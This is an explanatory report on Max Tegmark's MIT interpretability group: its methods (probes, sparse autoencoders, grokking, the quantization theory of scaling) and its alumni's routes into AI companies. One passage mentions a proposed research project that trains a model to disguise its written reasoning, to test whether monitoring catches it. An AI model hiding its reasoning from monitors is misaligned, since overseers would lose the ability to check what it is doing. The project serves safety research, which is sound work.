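# Alumni of Max Tegmark's MIT group in industry interpretability and alignment research

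## Tegmark's group at MIT and the methods it taught

Max Tegmark, a physics professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), worked mainly on cosmology for about 25 years before moving his research group to machine learning around 2016. The group now concentrates on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Several of its students and close collaborators have gone on to do interpretability or alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend) at AI companies, including Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind.

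### From cosmology to neural networks

Tegmark comes from Stockholm, took his doctorate at Berkeley in 1994 and arrived at MIT in 2004, according to MIT's *Max Tegmark* page. He specialised in precision cosmology, which combines theory with new measurements to put tight limits on the free parameters of models of the universe. He was publicly concerned about AI before he changed research subject. In 2014 he founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats from AI, nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, and its *Max Tegmark* page still lists him as chair.

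In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast in early 2021, Tegmark recalled that his colleagues in the physics department had been polite about the new work but seemed to wonder whether he had lost his mind. By the time of the interview, the US National Science Foundation had committed 20 million dollars over five years to an institute for AI and physics at MIT and neighbouring universities, and his colleagues had stopped asking what the point was. He argued for a physicist's approach by comparing neural networks to rockets. Engineers trust a rocket because they understand Newton's laws, not because they fired many rockets and corrected the aim after each miss, and he wanted the same grounds for trusting a neural network.

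An early attempt was AI Feynman, a program that recovers formulas from tables of numbers. The group tested it on 100 known equations from *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, so they could check its answers. For each equation, they gave the program only a table of random inputs and the corresponding outputs. The program first trains a neural network to approximate the unknown function, then runs the network on inputs that aren't in the table. It looks for simplifying properties in the network's outputs and uses them to break the problem into smaller ones. It recovered all 100 equations.

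In *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), a long interview, Tegmark turned this into a general programme. The first stage is to train a black box that does something clever. The second, in his words, is "How do we get the knowledge out and put it in a safer system?" He also said that the field had landed in the worst case he had hoped to avoid, with very capable systems arriving sooner than he wanted and without anyone understanding how they worked.

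The Tegmark AI Safety Group lists three aims on its website, in increasing order of ambition: to diagnose whether an AI system is trustworthy, to improve its trustworthiness, and to guarantee it. For the second and third aims, the group works on automatically extracting what a network has learned. To guarantee trustworthiness, researchers would also have to rebuild the extracted knowledge in a form whose behaviour they can formally verify. On another Future of Life Institute page, also titled *Max Tegmark*, Tegmark explains that he wants a guarantee because he would trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only if he could prove it. The tools in the rest of this section mostly serve the first aim, diagnosis.

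A copy of the group's website from January 2026 lists Ziming Liu, Eric Michaud, David Baek and Josh Engels as doctoral students and Subhash Kantamneni as a master's student. University pages like this are often out of date about people's actual jobs.

### A network that adds on a clock

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) trained a small network with a method they developed, brain-inspired modular training. The method penalizes each connection in proportion to its strength and length, so that neurons that work together end up close together and a person can see the network's parts. The network learned addition modulo 59, which keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by 59, so 40 plus 30 gives 11. It trained on 80% of the possible sums and reached 100% accuracy.

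The network first replaces each number with a list of 32 values, which start out random and are adjusted during training. An activation is a list like this, made up of the values a network computes at one layer for one piece of input. It can be pictured as a point in a space of 32 dimensions. The network joins the lists for 40 and 30 end to end and passes them through two hidden layers, each of which produces a new activation, before it picks one of the 59 answers.

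Most large language models are transformers, which keep a long vector, called the residual stream, for each word or symbol of the text. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own result to it. In "40 + 30 =", the vector for the equals sign starts out holding little more than the identity of that symbol. One layer can add information about the 40 and the 30, a later layer can add information about their sum, and the last step reads the answer from the resulting vector.

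After training, the points for the 59 numbers in the small network no longer lay scattered. Liu and colleagues found two circles and, in three further dimensions, a bow tie. A circle suits the job, because adding 30 on a clock face means turning by a fixed angle. The position of a number around the circle is an example of a feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in activation space, so that an activation is a sum

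x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

in which each W is a direction and each x is the strength of that feature for the input at hand. A circle needs two directions, one for horizontal position and one for vertical, and so it already strains the assumption a little.

A researcher looking for a particular property can use a linear probe to find its feature, even in a network with no visible circle. The researcher records the activation h for many inputs, labels each input with the property, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b predicts the label. On the clock network, a probe for horizontal position would find the circle's first direction.

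Researchers use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) when they don't know in advance which features to look for. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each activation as a constant plus f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the strengths f equal to zero. It is trained to reproduce the activation accurately while using few dictionary entries. An SAE would find little to separate in the clock network. A language model handles clock times along with grammar, chemistry and football, so an SAE might split one of its activations into "time of day", "past tense" and a few dozen other entries out of many thousands. People name each entry by looking at the texts that activate it and guessing what they have in common.

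A causal intervention goes beyond observation by changing an activation to see whether the model's output changes as predicted. Liu and colleagues switched off the parts of the clock network one at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to about 15% without the first circle, 29% without the second and 34% without the bow tie. So the network relies on all three parts, but these results don't show how it combines them. The paper compares the parts to voters in a majority vote that corrects errors. This comparison seems somewhat doubtful, because if each voter were usually right alone, the remaining two should still get most sums right.

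### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe on the clock network might be able to tell from a number's 32 values whether the number is odd or even. Evenness alone doesn't predict the network's answer, since 40 and 30 are both even but their sum modulo 59 is 11, which is odd. The probe might still succeed because it has 32 weights to adjust and only 59 numbers to sort, so it can fit many labels that play no part in the network's arithmetic. To learn whether the network uses evenness, one would have to erase that information from the activations and check whether the sums are still correct.

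In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They tested probes on an untrained network with random weights, using a standard set of handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8% to 2% as the images passed through the random layers. The network itself could not recognise digits, so it was not using whatever information the probes picked up for that task.

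A probe's score measures how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a layer, so a low score does not prove that the information is missing. The same paper shows this in ResNet-50, a trained image classifier, where probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block that Alain and Bengio measured. Layers can only preserve or lose information about the image, so the error fell because the later layers had made the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use.

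Language researchers had worked through these problems before interpretability teams at AI companies made much use of probes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews their remedies. John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained probes on random labels, which a probe can reproduce only by memorising, and subtracted that score from the score on the real labels. Linear probes did better on this measure than more complicated ones. Another team, which included Belinkov, trained models on data in which a property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' activations. However, Belinkov also cites a study by Lovering and colleagues in which models tended to act in line with a property when it was easy to extract. A good probe result is therefore a reason to suspect that a model uses a property, but an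 intervention is needed to check.

### A physicist's way of working

The clock network is typical of how the group works. Its members tend to choose a task whose answer they already know and look inside the trained network for a simple shape or law. Then they disturb something to test whether the network relies on that shape or law. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) took this approach to grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later gets new ones right. They traced the late success to the moment when the network's internal points form an orderly arrangement.

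The group's interventions were not limited to activations. In a follow-up, *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used their account of grokking to produce delayed generalization in tasks that do not normally show it, and to shorten the delay in the arithmetic tasks that do. Some of the group's work also changes training to make the resulting model easier to interpret. Two examples are brain-inspired modular training and harmonic loss, which Baek, Liu, Riya Tyagi and Tegmark proposed in 2025 as a replacement for the usual training objective.

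This kind of research takes little compute. Every experiment in *Seeing is Believing* runs on an Apple M1 processor, usually in minutes and in two hours at most, so a student can test an idea within hours. But a network trained for one task may be a poor guide to a network that performs millions. Modular training can also hurt performance, even on small problems. It left accuracy on the clock task unchanged and lowered digit recognition accuracy by half a percentage point, but on one of the symbolic formulas it made the error about ten times larger, from a very low base.

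### Older roots, and what would count as influence

Linear probing began outside MIT. Belinkov traces it to two 2015 studies, one by Arne Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues, that trained classifiers on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Alain and Bengio followed in 2016, when Tegmark was just changing fields.

Toy models, small networks or simplified tasks that researchers choose because they can understand them completely, also come from more than one group. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Anthropic and Harvard studied how a network can store more features than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. They trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other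 three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition is the main reason for using SAEs, because if features outnumber neurons, reading the neurons one by one will not find them. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

Parts of that paper read like physics, with phase changes, jumps between "energy levels" and a comparison with the fractional quantum Hall effect. The MIT paper on grokking, released four months earlier, also had a toy model and phase diagrams. It may have influenced the later paper, but the similarities could also come from a shared training in physics, since Anthropic already had physicists, including Jared Kaplan, a co-author of its paper.

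Some of the documentable early borrowing went from Anthropic to MIT. *Seeing is Believing* opens by citing earlier papers led by Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson and Nelson Elhage, who all co-wrote the Anthropic paper. It also describes its circles as lined up with "privileged bases", Elhage and colleagues' term for sets of directions that a network's architecture makes special.

So similarity alone doesn't show that the group influenced a company's research. Three kinds of evidence can be stronger: researchers who moved, explicit citations, and methods that reappear. A researcher who leaves the group for a company brings skills along. Author lists and personal pages can usually show when the researcher moved, but not whether the company hired them for those skills or ever used them. Joint authorship is even weaker evidence. Michaud and Tegmark wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*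 (2025) with many others, including people from Harvard, the AI evaluator METR and the interpretability company Goodfire, which shows only that these people were in touch.

A citation often shows only that a paper's writers knew of a work. Two 2026 papers on grokking, *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* and *Two Speeds of Learning*, both cite work by the group alongside rival explanations of the same effect. To tell whether a paper builds on a source, disputes it or only mentions it, a reader has to look at the sentence containing the citation.

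The more distinctive a method is, the better evidence it is of the group's influence. Company researchers who train a linear probe could have learned to do so from almost anyone. A company paper that repeats an unusual test from an earlier MIT paper, on the same kind of task, is much better evidence, and it is nearly conclusive if it also cites the MIT paper and shares an author with it.

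## Where the students and postdocs went, and by what route

Two students Tegmark supervised at MIT now do research at frontier AI companies: Joshua Engels at Google DeepMind and Subhash Kantamneni at Anthropic. Wes Gurnee and Samuel Marks, who are also at Anthropic, wrote papers with Tegmark but were not his students. Of the other former students, one is a professor, one began a PhD elsewhere and one spent a summer at an interpretability company.

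### The career record

A dated author list is the firmest evidence of a move. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 7 May 2026) lists Anthropic as its only affiliation. Kantamneni is one of three joint first authors and handles correspondence from a company address, so he had joined by then, though he may have arrived months earlier. Marks is the last author, usually the senior researcher's place. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 21 October 2025) also lists Anthropic as Gurnee's affiliation.

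Joshua Engels is a research scientist on Google DeepMind's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment team and a former PhD student in Tegmark's group, according to his undated profile, *Joshua Engels (Josh)*, on the site of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers. It is unclear whether he finished the PhD. The profile does not credit him with a doctorate, and *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, 2025), which lists Tegmark as his adviser, is a master's thesis from May 2025. Kantamneni completed a master's degree under Tegmark the same month with *Towards AI Safety via Interpretability and Oversight* (Kantamneni, 2025).

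Among the alumni, Michaud gives the fullest account of his career, in a CV that runs to November 2025. He did a physics PhD under Tegmark from 2021 to 2025 and spent the summer of 2025 as a resident at Goodfire. The last two entries are talks, including one at Simplex AI Safety and the Astera Institute in Emeryville, California. He names no employer after Goodfire, either on the CV or on the homepage he wrote just after finishing his doctorate.

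Ziming Liu's doctorate has the same dates and supervisor. Tsinghua University's *Ziming Liu* page lists him as an assistant professor and mentions no postdoctoral position between the doctorate and that post, at Stanford or elsewhere. The Tegmark AI Safety Group still listed Liu, Michaud and Kantamneni as students in January 2026, after all three had finished their degrees.

Isaac Liao and Vedang Lad both completed a Master of Engineering with Tegmark in May 2024. According to his résumé (*Isaac Liao Resume*), Liao then began a PhD in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The last firm date for Lad's time at MIT is that of his thesis, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety* (2024), but he kept publishing with Tegmark. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) studied how well language models perform when whole layers are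 removed or swapped, and an expanded version appeared in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. No later post has turned up for Lad.

David Baek and Anish Mudide were still students when they last updated their pages, though either may have moved since. Baek began his PhD in September 2023 and joined the group that December. Mudide describes himself as a third-year undergraduate on a page that includes papers from 2025. According to MATS's *Anish Mudide* page, Tegmark advised him.

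The remaining people have looser ties to the group. Gurnee's doctoral thesis, *Towards an Artificial Neuroscience*, lists Dimitris Bertsimas as its only adviser. Ouail Kitouni and Niklas Nolte came through the group of Mike Williams, another MIT physicist, and Kitouni, Nolte and Williams wrote the first grokking paper with Liu, Michaud and Tegmark. The *Alumni* page of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), a federally funded institute at MIT and neighbouring institutions, lists Nolte at Meta AI. Kitouni's old page still lists him as an MIT doctoral student. IAIFI lists Silviu-Marian Udrescu, who led the second AI Feynman paper, as a former junior investigator but gives no later employer.

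| Name | Tie to the group | Years | Next posts | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Engels | PhD student | First joint paper May 2024; master's thesis May 2025 | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | MATS, undated |
| Subhash Kantamneni | Master's student | First joint paper 2024; thesis May 2025 | Place on a Berkeley PhD; then Anthropic | Kantamneni, May 2025; Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, May 2026 |
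| Eric Michaud | PhD student | 2021–2025 | Goodfire residency, summer 2025 | Michaud, November 2025 or later |
| Ziming Liu | PhD student | 2021–2025 | Assistant professor, Tsinghua | Tsinghua University, undated |
| David Baek | PhD student | December 2023 onward | None found | Baek, 2025 or later |
| Isaac Liao | Master's student | September 2023 to May 2024 | PhD at Carnegie Mellon; Jane Street internship | Liao, December 2025 or later |
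| Vedang Lad | Master's student | Thesis May 2024 | None found | Lad, May 2024 |
| Anish Mudide | Undergraduate advisee | First joint paper 2024 | None found | Mudide, 2025 or later |
| Wes Gurnee | Co-author | Joint papers 2024–2025 | Anthropic | Gurnee and colleagues, October 2025 |
| Samuel Marks | Co-author | Joint paper 2023 | Anthropic | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, May 2026 |
| Niklas Nolte | Co-author, from Williams's group | Joint paper 2022 | Meta AI | IAIFI, 2025 or later |
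| Ouail Kitouni | Co-author, from Williams's group | Joint paper 2022 | None found | Kitouni, undated and old |
| Silviu-Marian Udrescu | Student co-author | Joint paper 2020 | None found | IAIFI, 2025 or later |

The later posts of two other people, Tailin Wu and Peter S. Park, remain untraced. Wu was a student who worked with Tegmark on a 2019 theory paper and on the second version of AI Feynman. Park was the only Tegmark postdoc among the people named here, so this report has almost no information about where the group's postdocs went.

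### Engels and the route to Google DeepMind

In May 2024, in his earliest paper with the group, Engels showed with Michaud, Liao, Gurnee and Tegmark that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. Students in the group evidently did some of the day-to-day teaching. In the acknowledgements of *Automated Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2024), Liao thanks Tegmark for motivation and guidance, Engels for a close collaboration on the circles, and Liu for mentoring him and bringing him up to date with the group's research.

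That paper's four junior authors took different routes. Engels joined a safety team at Google DeepMind, Gurnee went to Anthropic, and Michaud spent a summer at Goodfire. Liao now trains very small models to solve visual puzzles, and in the summer of 2025 he interned at the trading firm Jane Street, where he built models to infer unseen activity in markets. He had been as close to the discovery as Engels, so working on the paper was not enough by itself to lead someone to a safety team.

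Engels then worked with someone outside MIT. MATS names him as its fellow on *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which Kantamneni and Engels wrote with Tegmark, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda. They presented it in 2025 at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* lists Nanda's affiliation as Google DeepMind, where he does interpretability research. MATS does not name Engels's mentor. Nanda seems the most likely, since he is a mentor in the programme, is the paper's last author and has since supervised MATS projects with Engels.

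By the middle of 2025, Engels had written a research paper with Rajamanoharan and Nanda. Both names recur in his later posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. One post announces a June 2026 paper with Engels as a primary contributor, Rajamanoharan as a co-author and Nanda as an adviser. Nobody has published when Google DeepMind hired Engels or who recommended him. The sequence is consistent with recruitment through Nanda, but also with an ordinary application backed by a strong list of papers.

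Engels has since become a MATS mentor. On MATS's *Joshua Engels* page, he offers fellows one to two hours of individual meetings a week and asks for people who have already driven the direction of at least one research project. Riya Tyagi, who wrote the harmonic loss paper with Baek, Liu and Tegmark, later worked under Engels and Nanda in the MATS 9.0 cohort.

### Kantamneni's move to Anthropic

Kantamneni co-wrote the sparse autoencoder paper with Engels but went to a different company. His earliest paper among the 37 machine learning publications on ML Anthology's *Tegmark, Max* page is a 2024 workshop paper with Liu and Tegmark on how transformers model a swinging spring. He next wrote a paper with only Tegmark on how language models add. He was then first author of the sparse autoencoder paper, with Nanda and Rajamanoharan among his co-authors. MATS names only Engels as its fellow on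 that project, so Kantamneni seems to have begun working with Nanda without a MATS place, perhaps through Engels.

In April 2025, Subhash Kantamneni was apparently planning to do a PhD. His contributor profile for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI, *Subhash Kantamneni*, 2025) mentions that Berkeley had recently accepted him for a PhD in electrical engineering and computer science. Within about a year he was at Anthropic. The published pages don't show whether he turned the place down, deferred it, or started and left.

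The outside paper explains Kantamneni's move to Anthropic less well than it explains Engels's move. Nanda and Rajamanoharan work for one of Anthropic's competitors, and none of Kantamneni's co-authors on ML Anthology's list was at Anthropic. His nearest connection there is Marks, the last author of the 2026 paper, who had earlier written with Tegmark and with Michaud. Either of them may have introduced Kantamneni to Marks. Anthropic may also have hired him on the strength of his papers alone, in which case he may have met Marks after he arrived.

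### Gurnee and Marks, who were never Tegmark's students

The order of events is different for Gurnee, whose story on MATS's *Wes Gurnee* page begins with the programme's winter 2022–23 cohort. Nanda supervised his work there on extracting concepts from superposition. The cohort's 58 fellows and 17 mentors worked online for six weeks and then together in Berkeley for two months. The programme included study groups on mechanistic interpretability and linear algebra, and workshops on research tools and technical writing.

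He then returned to MIT and finished his PhD, working with Bertsimas, Tegmark and MATS scholars from later cohorts. So he had an outside mentor and a project in the field before his first conference paper with Tegmark in 2024. That paper, on how language models represent space and time, became one of the four research chapters of his thesis. Another chapter adapts sparse classification methods to probing neural networks, which fits his degree from MIT's Operations Research Center better than it fits a physics group.

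Tegmark's group therefore probably didn't bring Gurnee into interpretability. He may have contributed as much to the group as he learned from it, since he also co-authored Engels's paper on circular features and Lad's study of layers. He submitted his thesis in February 2025 and was at Anthropic by October. MATS says he joined the interpretability team there after graduate school but doesn't give a date.

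Of the four people now at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, Marks has the weakest connection to the group. He and Tegmark wrote a 2023 paper on how language models represent true and false statements, but the group does not list him as a member. ML Anthology's page omits the joint paper, so its list is incomplete, and other such lists may be too. Marks is relevant here because he was later the senior author on Kantamneni's first Anthropic paper and because he worked with Michaud.

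### Michaud's collaborators and the Goodfire residency

Michaud had done AI safety research before he came to MIT. In the summer of 2020, as a mathematics undergraduate at Berkeley, he interned at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where he tested ways of finding faults in learned reward functions, the models that score an AI system's behaviour during training. He wrote a paper about this work with Adam Gleave and Stuart Russell. He had also worked with radio astronomers on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. His early start in safety was an exception, as Liu and Baek came to Tegmark from physics degrees and Liao had studied physics and computer science.

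Michaud and Marks co-wrote a 2023 survey with 30 others on problems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. In April 2023, Michaud gave a talk to David Bau's research group at Northeastern University. Marks, Michaud, Bau and three others later wrote *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which uses sparse autoencoders to trace how features inside a language model affect one another.

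Michaud lists no post at Anthropic, although the paper's first author went there. His next step was towards Goodfire, and he had also shared an author list with someone there. *Open Problems*, a January 2025 paper, lists both him and Tom McGrath of Goodfire among its 29 authors. That alone would be weak evidence of a connection, but Michaud was a resident at Goodfire that summer, studying how feature manifolds affect the scaling of sparse autoencoders. (A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a network represents a continuous quantity.) He then presented a workshop paper on this subject with McGrath and Liv Gorton.

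Michaud's residency at Goodfire is easier to interpret than most of these links because it has a start, a host, a research question and a result. But a residency is temporary, and nothing on his CV suggests that Goodfire offered him a permanent job or that he wanted one.

### MATS and outside co-authors as ways in

Gurnee, Engels, Mudide and Tyagi have all taken part in MATS. The programme has grown since Gurnee's time, and Mudide's cohort, in the summer of 2024, had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. Mudide worked with his mentor, Christian Schroeder de Witt of the University of Oxford, on a way to train sparse autoencoders with less compute. Engels, Michaud and Tegmark were also co-authors. Mudide had already been on one of the group's papers earlier that year, so the programme extended an existing MIT collaboration. He has also trained audio models at the company Phonic, and there is no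 public record of him working at a frontier company.

MATS cohorts now run for 12 weeks in Berkeley, and selected fellows can continue in London for another 6 to 12 months. Tegmark, a physicist, can teach a student to do research, but he can't show a company's research team what the student is like to work with. The program appeals to his students because a mentor who works on such a team can do this for them.

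The evidence that working with a mentor leads to a job at the mentor's employer is mixed. Engels joined Google DeepMind after writing with two researchers he went on to work with there, and Michaud spent his residency with a co-author's company. Gurnee and Kantamneni, like Engels, had worked with Nanda, who is at Google DeepMind, but both went to Anthropic. Nanda's help may have mattered more as training, or as a signal to employers in general, than as a route to a job at Google DeepMind.

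All of these cases are successes, which limits what they can show. In its description of the winter 2022–23 cohort, MATS names three notable alumni, including Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, but does not say what became of most of the other 55. To measure how much a MATS place or a paper with Nanda improves a student's chances of getting a job in the field, one would need to know how many people had the same advantages and did not get one.

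### Interpretability posts and alignment posts

Interpretability and alignment researchers often share teams and methods, but much alignment work needs only a model's training data and outputs. A student who learned to find circles in activations might do very little of that in an alignment job.

Gurnee's job is the most clearly focused on interpretability. MATS says he works at Anthropic extracting circuits (sets of connected parts that together carry out a computation) from frontier language models. The same page currently lists him under the heading "Model Psych and Biology".

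Engels's job is in alignment, where he works on post-training science and alignment stress testing. Post-training science is the study of how a model's behaviour changes in the later stages of training, when a developer turns a text predictor into an assistant. Alignment stress testing is the search for conditions under which a model's good behaviour fails. Most of the MATS projects he suggests are in these areas. One would measure how a model's persona shifts during post-training, and another would train a model to disguise its written reasoning to test whether researchers' monitoring methods still catch it.

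He still works on interpretability, though. MATS lists it as one of his two fields, along with AI control and monitoring, and he has published a series of research updates with Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team. Despite the team's name, these updates go beyond studying a model's internals. In one, the team traces many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. In another, the team builds simple agents that look for differences in behaviour between two models.

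Kantamneni and Marks are harder to classify by job title because their paper names their company but not their team. The paper itself is interpretability research, since its method turns activations into written descriptions. IAIFI gives neither a title nor a team for Nolte at Meta AI, so he can't be counted under interpretability or alignment. Of the two former students at frontier companies, Engels has an alignment post and Kantamneni does interpretability.

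### How many alumni, and what share

Strictly defined, an alumnus is someone Tegmark supervised who has since finished a degree with him or left. The six who qualify are Engels, Kantamneni, Michaud, Liu, Liao and Lad. Baek and Mudide were still students at last report. A looser definition also includes close collaborators, and the total depends on which ones are counted.

| Who counts | People | At a frontier company | Doing interpretability or alignment there |
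|---|---|---|---|
| Former students of Tegmark | 6 | 2 (33%) | 2 (33%) |
| The same, with Gurnee and Marks | 8 | 4 (50%) | 4 (50%) |
| The same, with Kitouni and Nolte as well | 10 | 5 (50%) | 4 (40%) |

Including Gurnee and Marks raises the share from a third to a half, but it also partly selects for the outcome being measured. Tegmark has many co-authors, and these two attract attention partly because they are at Anthropic.

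A broader count of alumni could include Tegmark's co-authors who were students or postdocs when they wrote with him. It would cover people such as Ziqian Zhong, Yilun Xu, Xiaoqing Sun and Matthew Chen, and someone would have to trace all of their careers, including those that did not lead to AI companies. Counting every co-author would be less sensible. ML Anthology's 37 entries for Tegmark include about 90 co-authors, 26 of whom appear only on *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. *Open Problems* lists three of those 26, Joshua Batson, Jack Lindsey and Jeff Wu, as affiliated with Anthropic. Nanda would also count as an alumnus, as would Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who co-wrote a 2017 paper with Tegmark.

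The strict figure is also uncertain. If Wu, Udrescu and Park count as former members, there are nine in total, and the later posts of four (these three and Lad) are unknown. The share at frontier companies would be 22% if none of the four works at one, and 67% if all of them do.

For a rough comparison, two of the eight former fellows IAIFI lists are research scientists at frontier companies, Anna Golubeva at Anthropic and Denis Boyda at Meta AI. That is 25%, against 33% for Tegmark's former students, but the groups are so small that one person changing jobs would reverse the order. ML Anthology lists no papers by Tegmark with either of them, or with Rumen Dangovski, a former IAIFI junior investigator now at Google DeepMind, although Dangovski did write one with Liao. Physicists and computer scientists from the same few buildings were evidently reaching frontier companies without Tegmark's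 help. His students might still differ from them in how often they go into interpretability or alignment, but this can't be checked from IAIFI's list because it doesn't give its alumni's teams.

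## Small solvable models and the quantization theory of scaling

The clock network shows how one small network does one task. Tegmark's group has also used small models to study why large networks improve as they grow. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). As developers add parameters or training data, the loss falls smoothly and roughly follows a power law, so each doubling cuts the loss by about the same fraction. Yet particular abilities, such as arithmetic, can appear quite suddenly.

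In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed one explanation for both facts. They suppose that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a single fact or a procedure for adding numbers, and a network has either learned it or not. A well-trained network learns the most useful quanta first, and a larger one also learns less useful ones.

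### From skill frequencies to a scaling law

Number the skills from the most used to the least used. The theory assumes that a randomly chosen prediction depends on skill k with probability

p(k) = 1 / (ζ(α+1) · k^(α+1))

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each prediction depends on one skill only. Its loss is b before the network learns that skill and a afterwards.

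A network that has learned the first n skills therefore has an average loss of

L(n) = a + (b − a) · (p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …)

For large n, an integral approximates the sum. The integral of 1/k^(α+1) from n to infinity is 1/(α·n^α), which gives

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α · ζ(α+1) · n^α)

Learning more skills can't remove a. The rest, the reducible loss, is proportional to n^−α.

If α = 0.5, the most common skill matters for 38% of predictions, the fourth for just under 5%, and the hundredth for about one in 2,600. A network with 100 skills lacks the relevant skill for about 7.6% of predictions, and a network with 200 lacks it for about 5.4%. Doubling the number of skills multiplies the reducible loss by 2^−0.5, or about 0.71. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, doubling the parameters has the same effect.

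Adding data reduces loss less efficiently than adding parameters, because rare skills seldom appear in the data. Suppose a network needs τ examples of a skill to learn it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p(k) examples of skill k, so the last skill the network learns, skill n, satisfies D·p(n) = τ. So n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.5, the loss exponent is one third in magnitude, and doubling the data adds only 59% more skills and multiplies the reducible loss by about 0.79. Halving the reducible loss takes four times as many parameters or eight times as much data.

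Some of the assumptions can be loosened. If a network without the right skill guesses from token frequencies, its loss is higher when the missing skill is rarer, but this adds only a small logarithmic correction to the power law. The loss still follows a power law because the skill frequencies are assumed to follow one, and the theory doesn't explain why they should or what value α should have.

The quantization theory predicts that the data exponent will be smaller than the parameter exponent, with a fixed formula relating the two. Michaud and colleagues compared this prediction with exponents from earlier studies by other groups and found the results too messy to support or contradict it.

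### Five hundred parity problems

To see the mechanism at work, they built a task with the right structure. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Exactly one of the first 500 bits is on, and its position indicates which of 500 subtasks to solve. In each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions among the last 100 bits is odd or even. These three positions vary by subtask, and the subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4.

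The networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. On any single subtask, the loss stayed flat, then dropped abruptly. The drops generally came earlier for more common subtasks, and the average loss over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly. So a smooth scaling curve can be the average of hundreds of sudden gains, at least on data designed to produce them.

Even here the measured exponents did not match the theory. For training steps, the theory predicts an exponent of about 0.29, but the measured value was about 0.45. Michaud and colleagues attributed this to rare subtasks, which the networks learned faster than expected. The time to learn a subtask grew as its frequency to the power −0.81, rather than the theory's −1. Putting −0.81 into the derivation raises the prediction only to about 0.35, which closes less than half of the gap. The short list of subtasks may explain some of the rest,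 since the loss must drop faster than a power law as a network nears the end of the list.

Other researchers have since tried to explain why the skills in such a network don't interfere with one another. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) uses a simpler model of the same parity task, with skills that are separate from the start, to predict when a real two-layer network will learn each one. The paper suggests that training changes the parameters behind a common skill much faster than those behind a rare one, so the network has nearly finished learning one skill before it makes much progress on the next.

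*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, reports that the quantization model predicts the parameter exponent well but usually underestimates the exponent for training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another at even intervals. This makes the two exponents equal, which seems closer to published measurements. Both models fail if the kth most common skill is used in proportion to 1/k, as word frequencies roughly are, because they then predict an exponent of zero, while real models do improve.

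### Looking for quanta in a language model

Michaud and colleagues looked for evidence from real language in Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI trained on the same text at different sizes. They measured the loss of seven models, from 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. The average loss of the six smallest fell as a power law in model size with an exponent of 0.083, so doubling a model's size cut its loss by about 6%. The largest model did not fit the curve, and they left it out of the estimate.

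On some tokens, the loss drops sharply at one model size, as in the parity task. On most, it improves at several sizes, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that these predictions draw on several quanta at once. They call such tokens polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes. This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any smooth curve. The sharp drops aren't conclusive evidence either, because some may be noise from having only one training run at each size.

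The group then tried to find the quanta. The gradient for a prediction lists how much the loss would change with a small change to each parameter. Two predictions that rely on the same part of a network should have similar gradients. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model had predicted with a probability above 90%, leaving out those it could predict by copying an earlier phrase. They compared the gradients of every pair and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into 400 groups.

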